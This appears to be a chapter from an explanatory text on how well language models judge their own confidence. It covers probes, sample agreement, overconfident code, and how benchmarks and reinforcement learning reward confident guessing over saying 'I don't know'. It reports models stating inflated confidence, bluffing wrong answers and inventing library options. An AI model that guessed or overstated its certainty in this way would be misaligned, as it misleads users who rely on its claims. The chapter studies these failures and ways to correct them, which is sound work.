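This signal's weakness is that it measures how predictable the wording is. A true statement can get a low score because it can be phrased in many ways, and a false one can get a high score because it follows a convention. For example, once a model has written the first half of a plausible option name, the second half may be nearly certain. Michael and colleagues ran into another problem, which written reasoning causes. If a model has just written "therefore the answer should be C", the probability of C in its final answer is close to 1 whether or not C is right.

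### Stated confidence

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to get, because a user can ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct, and the reply takes only a few extra tokens. But the model generates that number as text, and it need not match the token probabilities. In a hybrid method called P(True), a tester shows the model an answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token "True".

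Small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026).

The study by Michael and colleagues, which found 88% confidence against 79% accuracy, covers larger models. They registered their analysis plan in advance. They tested five models marketed as reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4) and six chat models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1). On most tasks, the models wrote a short explanation before giving their probabilities. The table shows accuracy, then average confidence, as percentages for three of the 11 models.

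| Question set | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 85 / 93 | 84 / 92 | 86 / 83 |
| Science trivia (SciQ) | 97 / 92 | 97 / 92 | 98 / 83 |
| Reading comprehension (SAT-EN) | 93 / 79 | 99 / 83 | 98 / 76 |
| Logic problems (LSAT-AR) | 36 / 86 | 45 / 71 | 97 / 82 |
| Rating supplied answers (HaluEval-QA) | 52 / 76 | 52 / 96 | 52 / 54 |
| Guessing age at death (LifeEval) | 55 / 60 | 54 / 50 | 54 / 54 |

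GPT-4o was more confident on the logic problems than on reading comprehension, although it got 36% of the logic problems right and 93% of the reading comprehension questions. The logic figures are rough because only 86 problems remained after the researchers removed unusable responses. In the HaluEval row, the models rated answers that the researchers supplied, about half of them deliberately false. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence in the supplied answers averaged 96%.

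LifeEval varies difficulty while keeping everything else the same. Given an American's sex and current age, the model guesses when that person will die. It then states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and official life tables supply the real chance. For the one-year margin, average confidence was 34.2% and the real chance was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 points between the two margins, when it should have risen by 82. The model was overconfident on the hard task and underconfident on the easy one, a pattern that psychologists call the hard-easy effect in people.

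On this test, the reasoning models' stated confidence correlated with the real chance at 0.94 on average, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. Part of the gap may come from memory, because more than 70% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed strong signs of recalling values from the life tables. The hard-easy effect persisted in responses without such signs.

### Revising confidence after a task

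People often judge their performance better once they have done a task. To test whether chatbots do too, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, asked people and chatbots to estimate how many items they would get right before a task and how many they had got right after it. They collected both estimates in three of their five studies, and no participant learned the correct answers in between. The table gives the averages for a game of identifying 20 sketches and a quiz of 22 trivia questions.

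| Task and participant | Correct | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches: people | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| Sketches: ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Sketches: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Trivia: people | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| Trivia: ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Trivia: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Trivia: Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
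| Trivia: Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

Gemini identified fewer than one sketch in 20 and then raised its estimate from 10 to 14. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's university news article on the research, reports that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations. That holds for the sketches but not for the trivia quiz, where both Claude models' estimates improved and people's did not. In the last study, on questions about an unnamed university, Haiku's estimates improved again, Sonnet's got slightly worse, and people's improved by a margin that was not quite statistically significant. ChatGPT's and Gemini's estimates did not improve in any of the three studies.

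Participants also rated each answer separately, so the researchers could calculate AUROC. On the sketches it was 0.79 for people, 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.74 for Gemini, although Gemini's figure rests on very few correct guesses. A chatbot can therefore badly misjudge its total score and still rank its individual guesses fairly well. The ranking was much weaker on the trivia quiz, at 0.50 for people and 0.48 to 0.65 for the chatbots.

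### Confidence under opposition

In a debate with one winner, the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%. If both claim 75%, at least one is overconfident, which is clear without judging the debate. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) used this fact to test ten models in 60 debates on policy questions. Each debate had three rounds, and each model privately stated its chance of winning after each of its speeches.

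The models' average confidence in winning rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended with confidence of 75% or more. Some models might have had good reason to expect to beat a weaker opponent, so the researchers also had each model debate a copy of itself. Confidence still rose, from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the models were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

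The design may somewhat exaggerate the rise in confidence, because each model was told to argue for one side and stated its confidence just after writing its own speech, before seeing the opponent's speech from the same round. But a coding agent that has just spent 20 steps on one diagnosis is in a similar position, because most of the text in its context supports that diagnosis.

### Agreement among repeated answers

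Measuring agreement means asking a model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and calculating the share of replies that give the most common answer. For longer replies, software first groups answers with the same meaning, then measures doubt by the entropy over these groups, called semantic entropy. Ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so a user can apply it by asking again in fresh conversations. It catches errors such as DeepSeek's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday.

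Checking whether repeated answers agree cannot catch an error that the model makes every time. If the agent names the same nonexistent library option in ten conversations out of ten, the answers all agree. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to the same question for each wrong answer, and separated the errors that the model repeated in all 15 from the errors that varied. They tested detectors on each kind, using four open models and two sets of factual questions. The ranges below are AUROCs.

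| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe of internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy was one of the best signals for detecting errors that varied between answers to the same question, but it did about as well as chance or worse on errors the model repeated. The other signals also did worse on repeated errors, so switching to another one doesn't solve the problem. In larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, varied errors were much rarer, while repeated errors were about as common or slightly more so. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of a larger model's mistakes, so checking whether its answers agree is less useful for catching mistakes.

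*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found the same weakness in a larger commercial model. It used 53 sets of runs that students had submitted for a graduate course, in which models answered each question 50 times, giving 265,000 answers in total. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and the answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and about as accurate. When it was told to reason step by step, 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

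Agreement still correlated positively with correctness for every model and task that Ding tested. Part of the false agreement on GPQA came from a preference for certain answer positions, such as the first option. That preference would not affect open-ended questions.

A second model can expose some of the errors that a first model repeats. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made the same error every time, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made that error on only 9.6%. But Ding found that some GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Models also shared some of the invented package names but not others.

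### Probes of internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as they process text. In the simplest kind, $a$ is the list of activations at one layer, often a few thousand numbers, and the probe learns a weight for each of them:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. Running a probe takes little compute, but training it requires access to the model's internals and a set of answers that someone has already marked right or wrong, and users of commercial chatbots have neither.

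In the table above, the probe was the strongest signal for both kinds of error. Those figures come from probes trained and tested on the same question set. When Tan and colleagues trained a probe on one set and tested it on the other, its AUROC for repeated errors was between 0.69 and 0.79. A developer would usually face this harder case, since no one is likely to have marked answers about their project as right or wrong.

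A probe can also detect an error in a model's working very accurately without predicting whether the model will recover from it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models of 3 to 8 billion parameters arithmetic problems with two to four steps, and in some problems replaced an earlier result with a wrong one. A probe distinguished the altered problems from the clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. But among the altered problems, the same probe was near chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong. Because the wrong number appeared in the text, the probe may have relied partly on surface features, although it also worked on kinds of error absent from its training.

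The best signal also varies from study to study. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) compared signals for predicting when a model's answer would fail and found a different order. P(True) scored 0.72 to 0.84 and the entropy of sampled answers 0.73 to 0.81, ahead of a probe at 0.58 to 0.72, with stated confidence last at 0.50 to 0.59. Earlier studies disagree about whether token probability or stated confidence is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that how researchers compare them can change the result even when the answers are the same.

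### Code that fails with high confidence

Factual questions have short answers, but a program can contain hundreds of tokens, and one wrong condition makes it fail. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested signals of doubt on code. In one of their examples, the model's average token probability was similar for a correct program that compares every pair of items in a list and a faulty one that compares only neighbouring items.

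The experiments used four open models trained for programming, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters: CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenCoder. The tasks came from three benchmarks that run the generated code against tests. HumanEval+ has 164 short tasks and MBPP+ has 378. BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks that make heavy use of existing libraries, and the models passed only 6.5% to 23.8% of them.

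The researchers calculated 17 signals from the generated code. Seven came from token probabilities, five from probabilities across several samples, three from the similarity between samples, and two from a language model's judgment of the program. They calculated six more from the prompt alone. No signal had an AUROC above 0.70 for any model on HumanEval+ or MBPP+. (BigCodeBench had too few passing programs for a stable figure.) The best of the 17 reached between 0.60 and 0.70, depending on the model and benchmark. Which signal was best also varied, so a developer can't assume that a signal that works for one model will work for another.

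Average token probability was above 0.88 for both passing and failing programs. On BigCodeBench, it was higher for failing programs than for passing ones with two models: 0.956 versus 0.943 for CodeLlama, and 0.920 versus 0.897 for Qwen2.5-Coder. It did not help to look only at the least confident tenth of the tokens, in case one doubtful line revealed the failure. On BigCodeBench, the probability of those tokens was also higher in both models' failing programs.

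Rathnasuriya and Yang then tried four ways to use or improve these signals.

**Accepting only high-confidence code.** On MBPP+, CodeLlama passed 46.0% of all tasks and 65.8% of the tenth on which it was most confident. Qwen2.5-Coder passed 65.9% overall and 80.0% of its most confident quarter. OpenCoder, the most accurate of the four models, passed 71.2% overall but only 67.4% of its most confident quarter. On BigCodeBench, none of the 285 programs in CodeLlama's most confident quarter passed, whereas a random 285 would have included about 18 that did.

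**Recalibration.** To judge rescaled scores, the researchers compared their Brier score with that of a forecaster who always states the overall pass rate $r$:

$$\text{Brier skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{r(1-r)}$$

A skill of 0 means that the signal predicts correctness no better than the overall pass rate does, and 1 means that it predicts perfectly. For CodeLlama on BigCodeBench, Platt scaling cut the Brier score from 0.856 to 0.061, but the skill was only 0.001. Nearly all of the improvement came from adjusting the confidence to reflect that the model usually fails. The highest skill for any model and signal was 0.041.

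Each model made 50 attempts at every MBPP+ task. The number of unsolved tasks fell quickly at first, then levelled off at about 90 of 378 for CodeLlama and 45 to 50 for the two best models. With repeated sampling, the developer also has to work out which of the 50 programs is correct.

**Prompts to abstain.** In one prompt, the researchers told the models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to write "I don't know", with a heavy penalty for mistakes. OpenCoder still answered a task about the difference of two squares with a program that tested for a sum of two squares. The researchers describe the same tendency in all four models but give no abstention rates, so this is the weakest of the four results.

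In their last experiment, the researchers measured effective rank in two of the models. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions a layer's activations spread over while the model processes a program. In many middle and later layers, it was higher for failing programs than for passing ones, which suggests that the internal states hold some information about correctness that the token probabilities do not show. The researchers call this analysis exploratory and did not build a detector from it. They also do not report controlling for program length, which could raise effective rank too.

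### From small open models to frontier models

Rathnasuriya and Yang leave open whether their results hold for larger commercial models. They chose small open models because the experiments needed token probabilities and internal activations, which companies often withhold. Outside researchers are therefore mostly limited to testing frontier models on stated confidence and agreement.

The best models of early 2026 stated their confidence much more accurately than the small ones did. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions in four groups: physical puzzles, exact calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models answered each question three times and gave a probability with each answer. One human volunteer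 answered every question once, with internet access and a minute per question. The skill column below was calculated by applying the Brier skill formula to the published averages.

| Participant | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Brier skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.28 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.50 |
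| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | −0.48 |

A skill of 0.44 is about ten times the best result in the code study, so these models' stated confidence does carry information about whether they are right. It has also improved quickly, with Anthropic's Opus models going from a Brier score of 0.191 (version 4.1) to 0.149 (4.5) and 0.103 (4.6). But newer models are not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was one of the newest in the test, yet it scored far worse than it would have by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

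However, the mix of questions makes the task easier than the coding session. Nearly all the models did well on the calculations, and nobody can know the colour of the kiosk, so a model can score well by recognising which group a question belongs to. In the coding session, the claims about the real options and the invented one are of the same kind. *ConfidenceBench* also uses only multiple-choice questions, and a developer's claims rarely come with four answers to choose from.

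Evidence from code and from agreement is less encouraging. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for finished code changes had an AUROC of 0.58, no better than the best signals from the small models. In a small exploratory check, Ding also found high agreement on wrong answers in recent Claude models, including Opus 4.7. The low AUROCs of small code models therefore don't reliably indicate how well a frontier model's stated confidence works on quiz questions, but they are a good reason to be cautious about its confidence in code.

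## How training rewards confident guesses, and attempts to reward accurate confidence

A base model that imitates its training text well must write some falsehoods, but later training could teach it to write "I don't know" instead. Assistants learn to decline some questions, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up person, but they still guess at many others. Kalai and colleagues trace much of this guessing to how developers score models. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed grading rules, and most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know".

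### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Under binary grading, a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, including "I don't know". An answer with a probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0 = p$$

Any answer with some chance of being right therefore beats "I don't know". There is at least one such answer if the number of plausible answers is finite and one of them is right. The best policy is to give the most likely answer, even if it is unlikely to be right. Guessing a random date for a stranger's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero.

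Even when a model can search the web, binary grading rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful. It also rewards false precision. A model that can only narrow a birthday down to autumn scores nothing for "sometime in autumn", but has about a 1% chance of a point if it names a date in that season.

Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that declines when it is unsure and one that always guesses. For example, suppose each faces 100 questions, knows the answers to 70, and would be right on 20% of its guesses at the other 30. The model that declines scores 70 and makes no false claims. The model that guesses scores 76 and makes 24 false claims, so it ranks higher on a leaderboard.

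Benchmarks affect how models behave partly because developers keep the training methods and model versions that score best. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a grader scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on whether an answer is right, training directly reinforces lucky guesses.

Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more hallucination tests to those that already exist will solve the problem. They note that a single test can correct a verbal habit, such as starting too many replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's scores on other tests. Hallucination is harder to correct this way because saying "I don't know" lowers a model's score on most of the tests that developers advertise.

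The argument shows which policy scores best, but not how much of the guessing in real assistants comes from grading. The paper includes no experiment that changes the grading and measures the effect on a model. It also acknowledges that later training has reduced some false statements, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Binary grading would encourage that reduction too, since the true answer earns a point and the misconception does not. Binary grading does harm mainly where the model has no good answer to give.

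### How ten benchmarks treat "I don't know"

To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards in June 2025.

| Benchmark | How it scores an answer | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Multiple-choice or exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | Match with a reference answer | None |
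| Humanity's Last Exam | Multiple-choice or match with a reference answer | None |
| IFEval | A program checks whether the text follows instructions | None |
| SWE-bench | The code change passes the project's tests | None |
| WildBench | A language model rates the reply from 1 to 10 | Partial |

SWE-bench is the closest of these to the coding session. It has 2,294 problems from real software projects. It gives the same score to a code change that fails the tests as to an admission that the model could not find the bug.

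Even WildBench, the one exception, may score an invented detail above an admission of ignorance. Under its instructions, a "fair" reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6 points, while a reply that does not help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4. "I don't know" could easily get the lower score. Benchmarks graded by a language model also encourage bluffing, because such graders sometimes mark long, wrong answers as correct.

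Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, which was above 70% for most models at the time. Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error does not measure hallucination. A model that gave every answer 0% confidence would have no calibration error if all its answers were wrong, and a calibration error of 100% if they were all correct.

The survey is small and more than a year old, and one of its leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. Some less prominent tests reward models for declining to guess. One includes a question about who probably planted a bomb, given only that a Christian and a Muslim both ran from the scene. The right answer is that nobody can tell. But the survey covers the benchmarks that companies chose to advertise. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, included GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

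### GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning

An early sign that later training can damage calibration came from two plots OpenAI published in 2023, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The plots compare the probabilities GPT-4 gave to answers on multiple-choice questions with how often those answers were right. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely afterwards.

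A binary reward can make a calibrated model overconfident. Suppose the model gives option A a probability of 60% and option B 40%. If it picks between them in those proportions, it is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it always picks A, it is right 60% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

If training were taken to its limit, the model would give a token probability of 100% to both an answer that was 60% likely to be correct and one that was 99% likely. The model would have lost discrimination as well as calibration, so no recalibration could separate the two answers.

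The plots are useful evidence for the argument about training because they compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning. They do not show which part of GPT-4's training caused the change, and they describe a 2023 model's token probabilities, which users never saw.

### Penalties that make declining worthwhile

Some exams discourage guessing by taking off points for wrong answers. India's JEE, an engineering entrance exam, does so, and the American SAT did in earlier years. Kalai and colleagues propose the same for benchmarks, with a confidence target $t$ in the instructions. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score of an answer is then

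$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ shows that this is positive when $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$. The $pt$ terms cancel, leaving $p > t$, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds the target.

The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. The paper prints the middle penalty as 2, but a penalty of 2 would put the break-even point at two-thirds. With these penalties, the two models from the earlier example score as follows:

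| Target | Penalty | Always guesses | Declines when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0 | 76 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 52 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 4 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −140 | 70 |

A small penalty would be enough to reverse the ranking. Guesses that are right 20% of the time lose points on average once the penalty for a mistake exceeds a quarter of a point.

Researchers have penalised wrong answers before, mostly in specialised hallucination tests and without telling the model the penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state a confidence target, because the right level of caution depends on the use. A single model that can read the target can adjust its caution and do best at every level, whereas under hidden penalties a cautious model may do best on one test and a bold model on another. They also want to change benchmarks that companies already use, such as SWE-bench,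 because adding another separate test would leave the existing ones rewarding guesses.

Under behavioural calibration, a model should decline to answer more often as the confidence target rises, but it does not have to state a probability. Testers can check this by comparing its accuracy and error rates at different targets.

A penalty helps only if the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. In the coding session, an agent that judged each of its 20 claims 80% likely to be right would do best to make all of them at a confidence target of 0.75 and none at 0.9. The developer would get either four false claims or no diagnosis. Telling a model about a penalty may also not be enough to change its behaviour. OpenCoder still solved the wrong problem when Rathnasuriya and Yang gave it an instruction of this kind.

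### Rewards for an honest probability

Another approach is to have the model state a probability and reward it for accuracy. The usual choice is the Brier score turned into a reward. If the model states confidence $c$, and $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward is $1-(c-Y)^2$. When the true chance of success is $p$, the expected reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-c)^2\right] + (1-p)\left[1-c^2\right] = 1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

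Only the last term depends on the stated confidence $c$, and it is zero when $c = p$. If the true chance is 70%, the average reward is 0.79 for a stated confidence of 70%, 0.75 for 50%, and 0.70 for 100%.

The square is essential because a reward of $1-|c-Y|$ would encourage the model to round every chance above one half up to certainty. When the true chance is 70%, the expected reward is 0.58 for stating 70% and 0.70 for stating 100%. A reward whose expected value is highest only at the honest probability is called a strictly proper scoring rule.

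A reward for confidence alone has a loophole. A model could give an answer that it has every reason to think wrong, state 0% confidence, and collect the full reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* by Damani and colleagues (2025) adds a Brier reward for stated confidence to ordinary reinforcement learning, so being right still counts. Suppose the two parts have equal weight, and the total reward is $Y-(c-Y)^2$. If the model states its honest probability, the expected reward is

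$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

An answer with a 90% chance of being right then scores 0.81 on average, and one with a 60% chance scores 0.36. The model does best by choosing its most likely answer and stating the actual probability that it is right. It still answers every question under this rule, so a user has to notice the low number beside a doubtful answer.

### An agent that learns which tasks it will fail

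Rewarding accurate confidence is harder for agents, because a single step can look sensible in a task that later fails. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) therefore scored the confidence at each step against the outcome of the whole attempt. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, working in three simulated environments, which were household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), text adventure games (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). At each step, it wrote an action and a number from 0 to 100 for its chance of completing the task.

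In the first experiments, the agent trained on recordings of its untrained version. The table gives the AUROC for predicting the outcome from a single step. The fourth column gives the AUROC of a simple predictor that uses only the step number and the agent's output length. The last column gives the trained agent's AUROC after Hathidara removed the influence of those two factors.

| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and length only | Trained, both removed |
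|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

The simple predictor did better than the trained agent in two of the three environments, probably because failing attempts tend to run longer, so a late step suggests failure. An AUROC of 0.72 on its own would therefore have been misleading. But after the same correction, the untrained agent's confidence was close to chance, at 0.479 to 0.534, so training did add information.

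The training improved the agent's stated confidence but made its token probabilities a worse guide to success. Before training, the entropy of the agent's tokens predicted success better than its stated confidence did. Afterwards, average entropy had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level, and low entropy had become a sign of failure in TextWorld and WebShop. This is consistent with the arithmetic for binary rewards, in which training concentrates probability on one answer. A developer who monitors token probabilities could lose a useful signal through this training.

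The exact form of the confidence reward made little difference to AUROC. On WebShop, six versions scored between 0.820 and 0.882, with overlapping error margins, while rewarding only the task gave 0.559. Even the version based on $|c-Y|$ reached 0.839, but AUROC measures only ranking, so this score does not show that the version produces good probabilities. The learning algorithm mattered more than the form of the reward. With the same reward, one algorithm reached 0.80 and 0.88 in two runs, a closely related one reached 0.61 and 0.68, and the model trained with a third never learned to write its confidence in the required format.

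Hathidara then trained the agent while it acted in ALFWorld, with six attempts at each task. The agent's expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before. Four versions of the confidence reward raised the AUROC over the first three steps by 0.05 to 0.10. A control version, which rewarded only the format, raised it by 0.02, with an error margin that included zero. Each version was trained only once, and the smallest of the four gains was marginal.

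Repeated attempts at the same task also showed what the agent had learned. It could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail. It had more difficulty telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, with only some early signs of success in TextWorld.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an agent makes six attempts at an easy task and succeeds in five, then makes six at a hard task and succeeds in one. It states 83% confidence on every easy attempt and 17% on every hard one, so it is almost perfectly calibrated. There are 36 ways to pair a successful attempt with a failed one. In 25 pairs, the success is on the easy task and the failure is on the hard one, so the success has the higher confidence. In ten pairs, both attempts are at the same task and have equal confidence. In the last pair, the failure has the higher confidence. Counting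 each tie as half, the AUROC is (25 + 5)/36, or 0.83, but among attempts at the same task it is 0.5.

Such an agent would help a developer decide which bugs to give it and which to fix by hand. But once it had produced a fix, the developer could not tell from its confidence whether that attempt had worked.

### What models learn from their own mistakes

When a model's trained confidence predicts its accuracy, the model may have learned to detect gaps in its knowledge, or it may have learned only its usual success rate on familiar kinds of question. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tried to distinguish these possibilities using ten small open models from the Qwen, Llama, Phi and Mistral families.

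The models predicted their accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions before answering them, then answered without writing out their reasoning. The researchers used about 10,000 questions on academic subjects, 100,000 medical questions and 100,000 arithmetic problems. The academic and arithmetic questions each came in a four-option and a ten-option version, which made five question sets. The training and test questions in each set covered different topics, so a model might train on other medical fields and be tested on ophthalmology.

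For each question, Yax and colleagues calculated accuracy as the probability the model gave to the right option. They also calculated output consistency, which measures how strongly the model favours one option, right or wrong. With $M$ options and an entropy $H$ over them, it is

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88. The two numbers are close on questions the model knows well and far apart on errors it would repeat almost every time.

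The researchers added a probe and a small set of trainable weights to each model, then trained both to predict the original model's accuracy. The trained version could make only these predictions and could no longer answer questions. Before training, the confidence that the models stated as a written number had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's correlation with accuracy on unseen topics was 0.73, and the correlation improved for every model and question set. Training may not account for the whole gain, because the researchers read confidence from the written number before training and from the probe afterward.

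On the medical questions, predictions from the trained version of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more closely with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They greatly overestimated accuracy on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. They also never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing, although the true figure was often lower. On arithmetic, the predictions correlated more closely with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

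The other models mostly showed the same pattern. Yax and colleagues suspected that it came from how much the test questions differed from the training questions. The arithmetic test used problems whose difficulty fell between levels the models had trained on, whereas the medical and academic tests covered new subjects.

To check this, they tested every trained model on all five question sets. The table shows the predictions' correlation with accuracy minus their correlation with consistency, so a positive number means the predictions followed accuracy more closely.

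| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic or medical | −0.14 |
| Academic or medical | All five sets | −0.13 |

Models that had trained on other subjects followed consistency on the arithmetic problems too, so arithmetic itself was not what made accuracy easy to predict. Across 38,581 individual test questions, the predictions likewise moved away from true accuracy and towards consistency as questions became less similar to the training questions. The models also learned to follow consistency early in training, and their accuracy on familiar questions later.

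Yax and colleagues describe consistency and accuracy on familiar topics as two kinds of self-knowledge. Consistency is a first-person signal, because the model can read it from its own internal state on any question. Accuracy is closer to third-person knowledge, which an outside observer could also acquire by watching the model answer many similar questions. The researchers compare this to knowing someone's taste in films, which does not reveal much about their taste in food.

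Hathidara's agent may have learned something of the third-person kind, since it could recognise difficult tasks but had trouble judging individual attempts. This would explain both results, but it is an inference across two quite different experiments.

A model can be as confident in a false claim as in a true one, and Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be impossible to detect from inside the model. If so, training for calibration would miss the same errors as checking whether repeated answers agree. But the probes of Tan and colleagues detected repeated errors fairly well, even on an unfamiliar question set. Tan and colleagues applied the probes to answers the model had already given, which may reveal more than the question alone. Yax and colleagues also tested only small, compressed models on multiple-choice questions, so results could differ for larger or reasoning models.

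For the developer in the coding session, the agent's confidence is probably more useful when a claim resembles its training examples. An agent trained on thousands of checked claims about popular date libraries might learn that it often invents their options, and report lower confidence when it names one. With an obscure library or the shop's own server, its confidence would more likely show only how strongly it favours one answer.

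### Abstention in current models

Some widely used tests now penalise errors. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, consists of factual questions on 41 topics, to be answered without web access. Its main score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. This is the confidence-target rule with a penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%.

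A model can do well on this score and still guess too often. For example, a model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the other 20 wrongly has a net score of 60, while one that answers 50 correctly and declines the rest scores 50, with no wrong answers. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, came first on both accuracy and the combined index but only 15th on the non-hallucination rate, which measures how often a model declines instead of giving a wrong answer.

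Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, shows a further shift towards answering. Anthropic ran this test on Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score of 0.57 was slightly below Mythos 5's, though within the margin of error, and above every other Claude model's.

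If the two models otherwise gave the same answers, the additional answers were right about half the time, which is the break-even rate for this benchmark. They would do more harm than good for anyone who loses more from a false answer than they gain from a true one. Mythos 5.1 declined only about 2% of the questions, so its net score of 0.57 means that about 77.5% of its responses were right and 20.5% were wrong. It declined about one in 11 of the questions it did not get right. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the same responses would score only 0.16.

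Fable 5.1 is no longer the newest version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor on November 9, with improvements in coding, reasoning and vision.

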